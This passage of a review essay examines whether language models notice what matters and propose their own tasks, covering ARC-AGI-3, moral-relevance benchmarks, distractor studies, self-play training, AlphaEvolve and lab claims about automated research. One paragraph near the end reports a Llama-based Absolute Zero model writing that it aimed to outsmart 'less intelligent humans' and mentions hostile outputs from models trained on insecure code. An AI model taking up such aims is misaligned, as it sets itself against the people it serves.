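The study also gives reason to doubt that analogies with familiar games held the early models back. People used outside analogies in 26% of their games, and models used them in 22% of the successful runs. One participant thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, found that it wasn't, and tried another route. GPT-5.5's mistake was to act on its comparison with Breakout for too long.

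Liu and colleagues included only people who finished, so these players may have explored better than most. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify much of what people said and did. When they checked 100 of its judgements about when a player had recognised a rule, 97 were correct. The models' beliefs were easier to identify because the models had written them down, while people don't say everything they think.

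### Finding a goal that someone else has set

ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, which it describes as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. But the designers decided in advance what would complete each level, and the game moves on when the player does it, so the player is inferring a goal rather than setting one. The games also require subgoals, such as refilling the bar in ls20 before it runs out.

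These tests don't test task proposal or goal revision. A system that ignored the door in ls20 and invented a more interesting puzzle with the same pieces would score zero. The prompt also gives winning as the goal, so a system that thought about it and decided the game wasn't worth winning would get the same score as one that never found the door. Astra's results are therefore not evidence for or against part C in its stronger senses.

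These tests do count against part B. Nobody told Astra which shapes or colours mattered in a game, and with the Provider Adapter it worked this out in nearly every case, usually in fewer moves than a person needs. A defender of B could say, with some justification, that people had told it indirectly by designing games that other people would understand, since a player can ask what the designer probably had in mind. But working out a designer's intentions from a few coloured shapes is an example of the ability that, according to B, machines lack.

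A better objection is that the games are small. Everything that matters is on the grid or has already appeared there, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level confirms that the player has understood enough to move on. ARC Prize itself describes the games' mechanics and goals as "closed-ended" and accepts that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A model asked to raise a restaurant's rating gets no similar confirmation that the person wanted honest improvements rather than fake reviews.

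Liu and colleagues suggest making such games harder by having objects behave contrary to common sense, delaying the effects of actions, hiding part of the situation, or asking players to build a device from parts whose combined behaviour they can't fully predict. These changes would make the rules harder to discover, but a designer would still choose the goal. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure "open-ended innovation", which might require a system to choose its own problem.

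## Tests of whether models notice the considerations that matter

An ARC-AGI-3 game puts everything that matters on one small grid. In ordinary life, the facts relevant to a decision are mixed with irrelevant ones, and some never come up unless somebody thinks of them. Researchers have mostly studied how language models handle this by giving them short stories about moral problems. If part B of the claim is right, a model should do well only when someone has already indicated which facts count.

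Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most test stories do indicate this. Any real situation has endlessly many possible descriptions, and they list five ways in which the writer of a test story does the reader's work:

- The writer keeps only details with obvious moral weight.
- Words like "steal", "lie" and "save" make it plain what is at stake.
- The story ends in an explicit dilemma, usually with a choice between two options.
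- The writer leaves out things that would catch the eye without mattering, such as the weather or the furniture.
- Readers expect people to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that whatever is left in the story matters.

Here is a tidy story of this kind:

> Dana promised to drive her elderly neighbour to the eye clinic, but her boss has offered her an extra shift at double pay. Should she break her promise or turn down the money?

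And here is an untidy version:

> It is raining, and Dana is eating toast in her yellow kitchen. On Sunday she told Mr Lewis next door that two o'clock would be fine. Her boss has sent round a message asking who can work this afternoon, at double pay. Mr Lewis is already at his window in his good coat, holding a folder from the eye clinic. The bus into town stopped running in the spring. Dana's car is blue and has half a tank of petrol. What should she do?

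The conflict is the same, but readers of the untidy version have to work out for themselves that Dana agreed to drive Mr Lewis and that he is counting on her. Nothing in the wording shows that the bus matters and the colour of the car doesn't.

A good adviser would need to do three things here: ignore the toast and the colour of the car; pick out the coat, the folder and the bus; and raise things the story leaves out, such as whether the clinic could see Mr Lewis another day or whether Dana is behind on her rent.

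### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment with tidy stories and another with untidy ones. They gave each story to six language models from 2024 and early 2025, and to members of the public. Each model and person had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why they mattered, recommend an action and say what further information would help.

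The 12 tidy stories came from published research. In one, a man named Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. The 12 untidy stories came from an unpublished collection, and GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan visits a family who might adopt a rescue cat. It is a warm day and a train goes by. Clutter covers the floors, and the three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story doesn't use a word like "neglect", and the question that follows is what else Ethan should do.

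Nearly 1,200 people recruited online then compared pairs of answers to the same story and chose the better one for each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry method, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head contests. The public's answers have a score of zero. If a language model's score is *β*, the chance that someone prefers its answer to the public's is

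1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>).

GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the tidy stories therefore means people would choose its answer about 58% of the time. The table gives these percentages for the task of identifying morally relevant features. A dash means the difference from the public was not statistically significant.

| Model | Tidy stories | Untidy stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
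| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four of the six models beat the public on the tidy stories, but none did on the untidy ones, and three did worse than the public. Claude and Gemini were also worse than the public at weighing the features in the untidy stories. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the difficulty seems to be in the early steps.

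How the models compared with people changed, but it is hard to say how much of the change came from the untidiness. No story appeared in both versions. The models might have seen the published stories in training, but not the unpublished ones. Different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments, and different people judged them, mostly North Americans for the tidy stories and mostly Britons for the untidy ones. GPT-4o also had an unusual advantage on the untidy stories because it had rewritten them.

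The comparison also somewhat favoured people, because the researchers selected the best human answer to each story but used the first answer from each model. They also recruited professional moral philosophers for the untidy stories, and were surprised that the philosophers did no better than the public at anything. Perhaps moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday problems, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. On average, about 73% of the judges of a given pair agreed with the majority. Eight people choosing by coin toss would average about 64%, so the judges agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict.

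Oka (2025), an independent researcher, tried to reproduce the frame problem itself in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. Oka told each model that it was a guide in a city and listed ten things going on there, including children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected a user's route to the library and which it could ignore, then suggest a way there. The same prompt then added that the path near the café had closed and that the user wanted to catch a train to a museum afterwards.

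The museum trip is a clever part of the test because it makes a model reconsider a fact it may have just dismissed. Train delays don't matter to someone walking to the library, but they do once that person plans to catch a train to the museum.

Each answer could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. Over five attempts, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and several scored ten or less.

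These scores are not very reliable, because Oka had GPT-4o mark all the answers, including its own. The answers had numbers instead of names, but a model may still give higher scores to answers in its own style. The prompt also leaves out where the library is and how the streets connect, so nobody could check whether a suggested route was good.

Even a perfect score would not have satisfied Fodor or Dennett, because the prompt had already reduced the facts about a city to ten sentences, few enough for Dennett's third robot to sort by relevance.

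Asking a model about Dennett's robots has the same limitation. Suppose a prompt says that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the model advises taking the bomb off first. The model has connected two facts that the first robot failed to connect, which would have been an achievement in 1984. But whoever wrote the prompt chose those two facts from everything in the room, and the model probably saw the story in training. Success would be more impressive if the prompt described 500 objects, mentioned the bomb once in the middle and asked only for the quickest way to fetch the battery. A robot with a camera would have a harder task still, because nobody would have described the room for it.

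### Ignoring what does not matter

Several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in July 2026. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight models released that year, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 short stories about moral conflicts among relatives, colleagues, institutions and outsiders. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every story, first without distractions and then with several kinds:

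- an unrelated anecdote before the story, which could be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant
- irrelevant details inside the story
- an unrelated earlier conversation with a user

If a model knows what matters, its list should stay much the same. To measure this without human judges, the researchers used a program that converts a piece of text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

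**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. For each feature in one list, the program found the closest match in the other list, and the researchers averaged these similarities.

The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. The researchers also calculated a floor for each model from its answers to unrelated stories, which should have little in common. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every model stayed at least 0.15 above its own. A 2024 model with only half a billion parameters fell to about the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. The distractions did usually change how many features a model listed, which Kilov and colleagues interpret as a change in how finely the model divided up the same content.

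That is plausible, but an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of a story, and a distraction makes it forget the one that should decide the matter. If the other seven still have matches with a similarity of 0.86, and the forgotten one has a match of only 0.61, the average is

(7 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 8 ≈ 0.83.

The score has hardly changed, although the advice might now be wrong. A stable list can also be a bad one. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same vague answer to every story would look perfectly stable. But its floor would also be high, which would reveal the problem.

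The stories were also still fairly tidy. In the sample story, Anika Patel's family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members, and she wants to pay an agency instead. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, rustling paper and a spoon tapping a glass, but it still ends by stating her choice between respecting family structures and revising inherited roles. The untidy stories in the 2025 study had clutter added and much of their loaded vocabulary removed, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The newer study shows that 2026 models aren't easily distracted by clutter when the dilemma is stated explicitly. It doesn't show whether they have overtaken people, because it had no human participants.

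Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, measured decisions instead of lists and found larger effects in some models. They were following up psychology experiments suggesting that people are more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Before each moral choice, the model read an anecdote about something that had supposedly happened to it. In one unpleasant anecdote, a drunk man with greasy hair grabs its sleeve outside a station. In a neutral one, it brushes out an elaborate hairstyle after a party.

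The choices came from a set of 1,367 scenarios, about half of which had a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the action that followed a moral rule, *p<sub>f</sub>*, and to the one that broke it, *p<sub>v</sub>*, and calculated

*p<sub>f</sub>* / (*p<sub>f</sub>* + *p<sub>v</sub>*).

The table gives the average for the clear cases, as a percentage.

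| Model | No anecdote | Neutral anecdote | Unpleasant anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that a distraction can shift moral judgements by about 30 percentage points, but in the clear cases only Llama's choices moved that far. Even a neutral anecdote produced about two-thirds of Llama's drop, so it had trouble with extra text of any kind. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four, barely changed its choices.

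The effect appeared in more than one kind of question. When Qwen3 judged 500 everyday actions, an unpleasant anecdote raised the average probability it gave to "It's wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1%. When it judged 250 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, an unpleasant anecdote cut the average probability it gave to the post's writer being at fault from 48.5% to 12.4%. A neutral anecdote cut it to 22.1%, so most of this change came from having any anecdote at all. Unpleasant pictures had a weaker effect than unpleasant text. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, but letting them reason before answering reduced the effect in the clear cases.

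The models may not have misjudged what was right. The prompt asked what "you" would do after the experience in the anecdote, and the models normally had to reply with a single letter. When Qwen3 could reason first, its reasoning mentioned that a person who had just had that experience might be in a bad mood, so it may have been predicting how a character would behave. The result is still a concern for using such a model in counselling, where unpleasant experiences come up often.

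The July 2026 study used the same written anecdotes and found that the models' lists of relevant features stayed stable. Its models were newer and mostly much larger, and they reasoned at length before answering. Listing what matters is also a different task from choosing what to do, so a model might list the relevant features well and still let an anecdote affect its choice.

Arithmetic is a cleaner test because nobody disputes the answers. In a 2024 paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by as much as 65% in the worst-affected model and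 by 17.5% in OpenAI's o1-preview.

This mistake has something in common with the last item on Kilov and colleagues' list. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need. A model trained on thousands of them, like a child who has practised them, could learn to treat every number as relevant, including the five small kiwis.

Reasoning models still made such errors, but less often. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives could more than double a model's chance of getting a mathematics problem wrong. They had searched for sentences that would cause mistakes, so an ordinary stray remark probably does less harm. And a model that normally gets 2% of problems wrong would still get about 96% right if its error rate doubled.

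### Raising what nobody mentioned

Ethan's story describes the children's clothes, but in other cases the decisive fact is missing and a good adviser has to ask for it. In the last task of Kilov and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models and members of the public had to name further information that might be relevant. Four of the six models did better than the public on the tidy stories. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the public on the untidy ones, although it was among the worst at picking out relevant facts already in the story.

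Models may be much less likely to indicate that they need more information when they could give a verdict instead. Shaw and colleagues gave all four models the forum posts about disputes, and one of the five permitted verdicts was that the post didn't contain enough information. No model gave this verdict an average probability above 0.05%, with or without a distracting anecdote. The posts are long, and most may well have contained enough information, but the writers were describing their own quarrels, so such low probabilities are surprising.

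Researchers can determine exactly what is missing from a logic puzzle or mathematics problem. QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, uses problems that each lack one necessary fact. Such a problem might ask how far a train goes at 60 kilometres an hour without saying for how long. The model has to choose the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The leading models of the time did very well at school mathematics but got only 40–50% right in logic and planning. They sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact.

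QuestBench therefore measures something that ordinary tests of reasoning miss. But the model is told that a fact is missing, and that fact is always one that the problem's rules define. Nothing in Dana's story indicates that her rent is missing, so someone has to think of it.

Testing whether a model notices what matters is difficult because evaluators can assess only the features they anticipated, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. There is no general account of how people identify the morally relevant features of a new situation, so researchers decide case by case what a good answer should include. A model that raises something important outside the marking scheme may get no credit.

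For example, the noisy version of Anika Patel's story mentions that she works as a nurse, which the study's design treats as irrelevant. But a nurse might be unusually well placed to judge whether a paid agency would look after her relatives properly, and her family might expect more of her because of her job. A model that noticed this would list a feature with no close match in its earlier list, and its score would fall slightly. Two experts had checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they didn't matter, but two experts can overlook the same thing. Shaw and colleagues likewise say they can't guarantee that their anecdotes are irrelevant for every purpose.

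Judges who compare whole answers, as in the 2025 experiments, can credit a point that nobody foresaw, but they may also prefer familiar points or long answers. Kierans and colleagues add that a model can earn marks for mentioning a consideration without using it. For example, it might list Mr Lewis's eyesight among the relevant features, then recommend the extra shift for unrelated reasons.

Researchers have tested this ability least of the three, and they have hardly tested whether models notice a consideration without being prompted to look for it, which is the form that matters most for part B. Asking a model for the morally relevant features of a story reveals that morality is relevant, and asking what else it would like to know prompts it to look for gaps. People rarely ask questions this way. Dana would be more likely to ask for help writing a message to accept the shift, and mention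 in passing that her neighbour has his coat on. Someone playing chess might ask for the best move and add that the kitchen smells odd.

A test could hide considerations like these in thousands of ordinary requests and count how often the model raised them. People who had not written the requests could judge any unexpected points afterwards, to deal with the problem that Kierans and colleagues describe. They would also need to count irrelevant warnings, because a model that mentioned fire safety in every conversation would never miss the smoke, even though it wasn't distinguishing between what matters and what doesn't.

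## Systems that propose their own tasks and research questions

A model that mentions the smoke during a chess game brings up something the player left out, but the player still chose the task. One version of part C is that machines can't propose their own tasks. Researchers have been working since the 1990s on machines that choose what to learn next. They usually replace the reward for finishing a given task with a reward for learning something.

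### Rewarding a robot for learning

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to choose its own activities, much as infants do. A baby surrounded by other objects rarely plays with the toy an adult has picked out, and may prefer the adult's keys. The researchers took this approach because nobody could design a separate reward for each of the thousands of skills a robot might need.

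Surprise is one candidate for a general reward. The robot learns to predict what its actions will do, a second program learns to predict how wrong those predictions will be, and the robot takes the action expected to produce the largest error. This works in tidy settings, but some things in a real room stay unpredictable however long the robot studies them. If running fast into a wall makes the robot bounce in unexpected ways, it may keep running into the wall.

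A better reward is learning progress, the amount by which prediction error falls. Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, watch television static or bat at a toy. Its error is 0 for the wall and 0.9 for the static, and practice changes neither. For the toy, practice lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.4. A robot rewarded for high error watches the static, while one rewarded for progress plays with the toy, because the toy gives it a reward of 0.2 and the other two give it nothing. It moves on when its error on the toy stops falling.

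The robot also has to compare its errors on similar activities. If it compares only its last two errors, it gets a reward of 0.5 for switching from gripping, where its error is 0.8, to following a moving object, where its error is 0.3, even though it has learned nothing. In some designs, the robot therefore measures its progress against earlier attempts in similar situations. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot, placed on a baby's play mat, began with activities that were easy to learn and gradually moved to harder ones, though nobody had set the order.

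Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, review agents that go further and set themselves goals. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". In their definition a goal has two parts, a description of what to achieve and a function that measures progress towards it. The agent also needs a way to choose between goals. One rule gives each goal the value

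(1 − success rate) × learning progress.

If an agent is improving by 0.2 at each of two goals, and succeeds 30% of the time at one and 80% at the other, multiplying its progress by its failure rate gives the goals values of 0.14 and 0.04, so it practises the one it is worse at. Because the rule ignores whether progress is positive or negative, the agent also goes back to skills it is losing.

In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues describe, an engineer defined every possible goal beforehand, for instance as all the positions a block could occupy, and the agent decided only which to try next. These systems don't refute C outright, although their name suggests they do. A few systems learned their own measure of success. Another, IMAGINE, made new goals by recombining the words of goals it had already met. For example, an agent that knew "grasp the red ball" and "push the blue box"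 could give itself the goal "push the red ball".

### Telling interesting tasks from learnable ones

An agent can make learning progress on a pointless skill as well as a worthwhile one. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways indefinitely. Earlier researchers had tried to write formulas for what makes a task interesting, but their systems scored well by doing trivial things. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model judge which tasks were interesting, reasoning that people constantly write about what interests and bores them.

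They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and mixed them with 90 repetitive ones ("collect seven wood") and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They gave GPT-3 the tasks the agent could already do, and it judged which others were interesting. When choosing what the agent would practise, the program cut the weight of the boring tasks to a thousandth. An agent that practised tasks at random learned three of the 15, one guided by learning progress alone learned nine, and one that also used GPT-3's judgements learned 14.

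The researchers had decided which 15 tasks counted as interesting, though, and their prompt described the "ultimate goal" as learning as many interestingly different skills as possible. GPT-3 could recognise what they would find worthwhile, which a formula for learning progress can't do, but this is closer to inferring their goals than to having a view of its own.

In a second experiment, which had no list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. When told that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a step modelled on how researchers check the literature. A language model compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones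 and judges whether it is different enough to add.

### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model both jobs, setting problems and solving them. The problems are about short computer programs, and training repeats this loop:

1. The model writes a program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program twice. If it works and gives the same output both times, the exercise is valid.
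3. The model attempts the exercise with one piece missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. The computer checks the attempts. Training rewards the model as solver for correct answers, and as proposer for exercises of the right difficulty.

The proposer's reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, but the reward is zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. In eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.875, two give 0.75, and seven give 0.125.

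This seems to favour exercises that are barely solvable, but those would often defeat all eight attempts and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>,

which is highest, at 0.65, when *p* is about 0.26. An exercise that the solver gets right once in a hundred attempts earns only 0.07 on average. With eight attempts, then, the rule pushes the model towards exercises that it solves about a quarter of the time, and says nothing about their subject.

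The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Starting from that, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average in mathematics from 23.9% to 39.1% and in coding from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

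Most of the improvement didn't depend on training the model to write better exercises. In a version built on a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues had the model write exercises but didn't train it to write better ones, the average still reached 45.4%, four-fifths of the full method's gain. Hiding the model's earlier exercises from it while it wrote new ones had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8%, possibly because the exercises became less varied.

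Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that the exercises got harder as training went on. The trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts at each problem, but the originals did at least as well when given many. Chae and colleagues conclude that training on exercises it sets itself makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, as reinforcement learning on problems written by humans often does. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models gained more in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

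### Whether the rule for a good task is the end

In all of these systems, people chose the standard for a good task, whether that was learning progress, interest to people as estimated by GPT-3, or a moderate success rate. A defender of C can say that this standard is the system's final goal, that it came from outside the system, and that every task the system sets itself is a subgoal.

One of Chae and colleagues' experiments supports the defender. They changed the rule so that the proposer's reward was highest when the solver succeeded half the time. Two successes in eight now gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.75, and four gave 1 instead of 0.5. Accuracy was 2% lower. But the researchers had changed what counted as a good problem by editing one formula, and the model had no mechanism for favoring the old one.

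This defence also applies to children, whose curiosity came from natural selection. If an outside origin disqualifies the machine's choices, it also disqualifies those of a girl who invents a playground game, yet few people would say that she has only found a new means of learning.

A better reason to distinguish them is that the girl can abandon the game because her brother is crying or because she would rather draw. *Absolute Zero* can propose only programs that give the same output every time, so it could never propose studying whales or setting fewer exercises. People fixed both the range of possible tasks and the rule for choosing among them. Within that range, the system does propose tasks, in a stronger sense than a script that generates random chess puzzles, because it adjusts them to what the solver can do.

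While solving a problem, a version of the system built on a Llama model wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues treat this as a warning about safety, but they don't report that the statement guided what the model did next. It is poor evidence that the model had a new final goal, as are the hostile answers from models trained on insecure code.

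General-purpose models have a wider range, because a user can ask one for a project in any field. It is then hard to say what makes a project worth doing. A learner could make steady progress at a suitable level of difficulty by memorising a telephone directory, but a research question has to matter to somebody other than the learner.

### Searching for answers to a question people chose

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, avoids this difficulty by having people choose the question. They supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. Language models then generate changes to the program. AlphaEvolve scores each new version, keeps the promising ones, and gives some of them to the language models to use in the next round.

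AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four grid can be treated as a two-by-two grid of blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers. Another of its programs assigns jobs to machines and recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

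Like AlphaGo's move 37, these are new ways to reach a fixed goal. AlphaEvolve's search had no way to assess whether reducing the number of multiplications was worthwhile, and its developers name the need for an automatic evaluator as its main limitation. A language model could write the evaluator, as GPT-4 did for the kitchen tasks, but a person or system would still have to decide what it should measure.

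### How good are models' research ideas?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, was the first large comparison of research ideas from a language model and from specialists. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics in language processing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics in the same format. Another group of specialists then scored all the proposals without knowing which ones the model had written. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84. The reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

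Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model generated on a topic were distinct. The model was also not compared with people's best ideas, since most participants thought of their idea on the spot and rated it as about average for them.

A proposal can be attractive because nobody has yet found its flaws. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from a model and some from other researchers. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed. After the ideas were carried out, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The model dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence about how to judge research ideas than about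 what the best models can now propose.

Researchers call the ability to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing "research taste", and part of it is predicting which ideas will work. In a 2025 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from AI papers and tested whether AI models could predict which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up earlier papers, and it got 77% right. On a sample of language-processing questions, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human specialists.

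That is evidence that training can improve a model's judgement about which ideas will work. But the benchmarks were given in the question, so the model never had to decide whether a higher score on them would be worthwhile. A model that predicts well which ideas will work could still choose problems that nobody needs solved.

Having a good question isn't enough to produce good research either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two projects is a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents were given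 their questions and completed the engineering, so they failed at some other part of the research.

### What two laboratories say about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of how much of their research AI now does, but outsiders can't check the figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

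The company supports this with a breakdown of what its coding agents write. It sorted their output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through designing and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. But this measures only the quantity of output, and a decision about what to study may take one sentence while the code to study it takes thousands of lines. Stronger evidence is that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

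Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans supervised the work. Claude could also lead a project without having decided that it was worth starting, so people could have chosen every question.

OpenAI doesn't expect this division of labour to last. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, the automated researcher that the company hopes to have by March 2028 would generate research questions itself.

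### Who chose OpenAI's mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they contain claimed solutions to hundreds of long-standing open problems. If many of the proofs are right, this is the most impressive research output by an AI system so far, so it matters where the questions came from.

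OpenAI says it submitted about 4,000 problems to the model during an internal evaluation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so the model didn't choose them. Mathematicians must have formulated the long-standing ones years earlier. The press accounts don't explain how OpenAI compiled its list, so some problems may have come from published collections, its own staff or even another model. OpenAI also decided which results were significant enough to publish. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so if each family answers one problem, OpenAI published work on about 9% of the list.

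The model may have proposed some of its own tasks within the families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include consequences and alternative proofs of its main result. If the model proved a theorem and then worked out a consequence that the prompt hadn't requested, it chose a small problem of its own. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so we can't tell whether this happened.

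OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A prompt could contain a bare conjecture or suggest which branch of mathematics to try. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The proofs are easier to check. By 7 October, OpenAI had computer-verifiable versions for about 42% of the main results. It had also withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

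Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses more about how its separate set of unsolved problems was compiled. Working mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board kept those it considered at least moderately interesting. A program also had to be able to check any solution. This condition is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes questions such as which new definition would make a field easier to understand.

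### Is formulating the problem most of the work?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that AI systems succeed because people have already done the hard part. He lists 17 human contributions to a language model's performance, including the training data, the training task, the prompt and the "selection of problems to solve". He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting its parameters.

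Roitblat's best example is a puzzle. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes cover it exactly. If someone cuts off two opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try one arrangement after another, but anyone who thinks of the colours knows at once that it can't be done. Each domino must cover one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Roitblat holds that current models can't make this kind of switch, from trying arrangements to counting colours, unless someone has designed the new approach into them. They can report the answer to this puzzle only because people have written about it.

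His tally undercounts the machine's contribution, because it describes how a model learns and omits what it can do afterwards. By that measure, a student's contribution to an exam would be the changes in her synapses. The claim about insight has also become harder to defend. The obvious approaches to old conjectures have usually failed already, so if even a modest share of OpenAI's proofs hold up when checked, the model probably found some new ways of looking at a problem on its own.

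However, the proofs don't address his point about selection. Conjectures that mathematicians have stated precisely are close to what he calls well-structured problems, the kind found in small worlds such as chess. He says a general intelligence would have to handle the whole process, from noticing a problem to specifying it and checking the answer.

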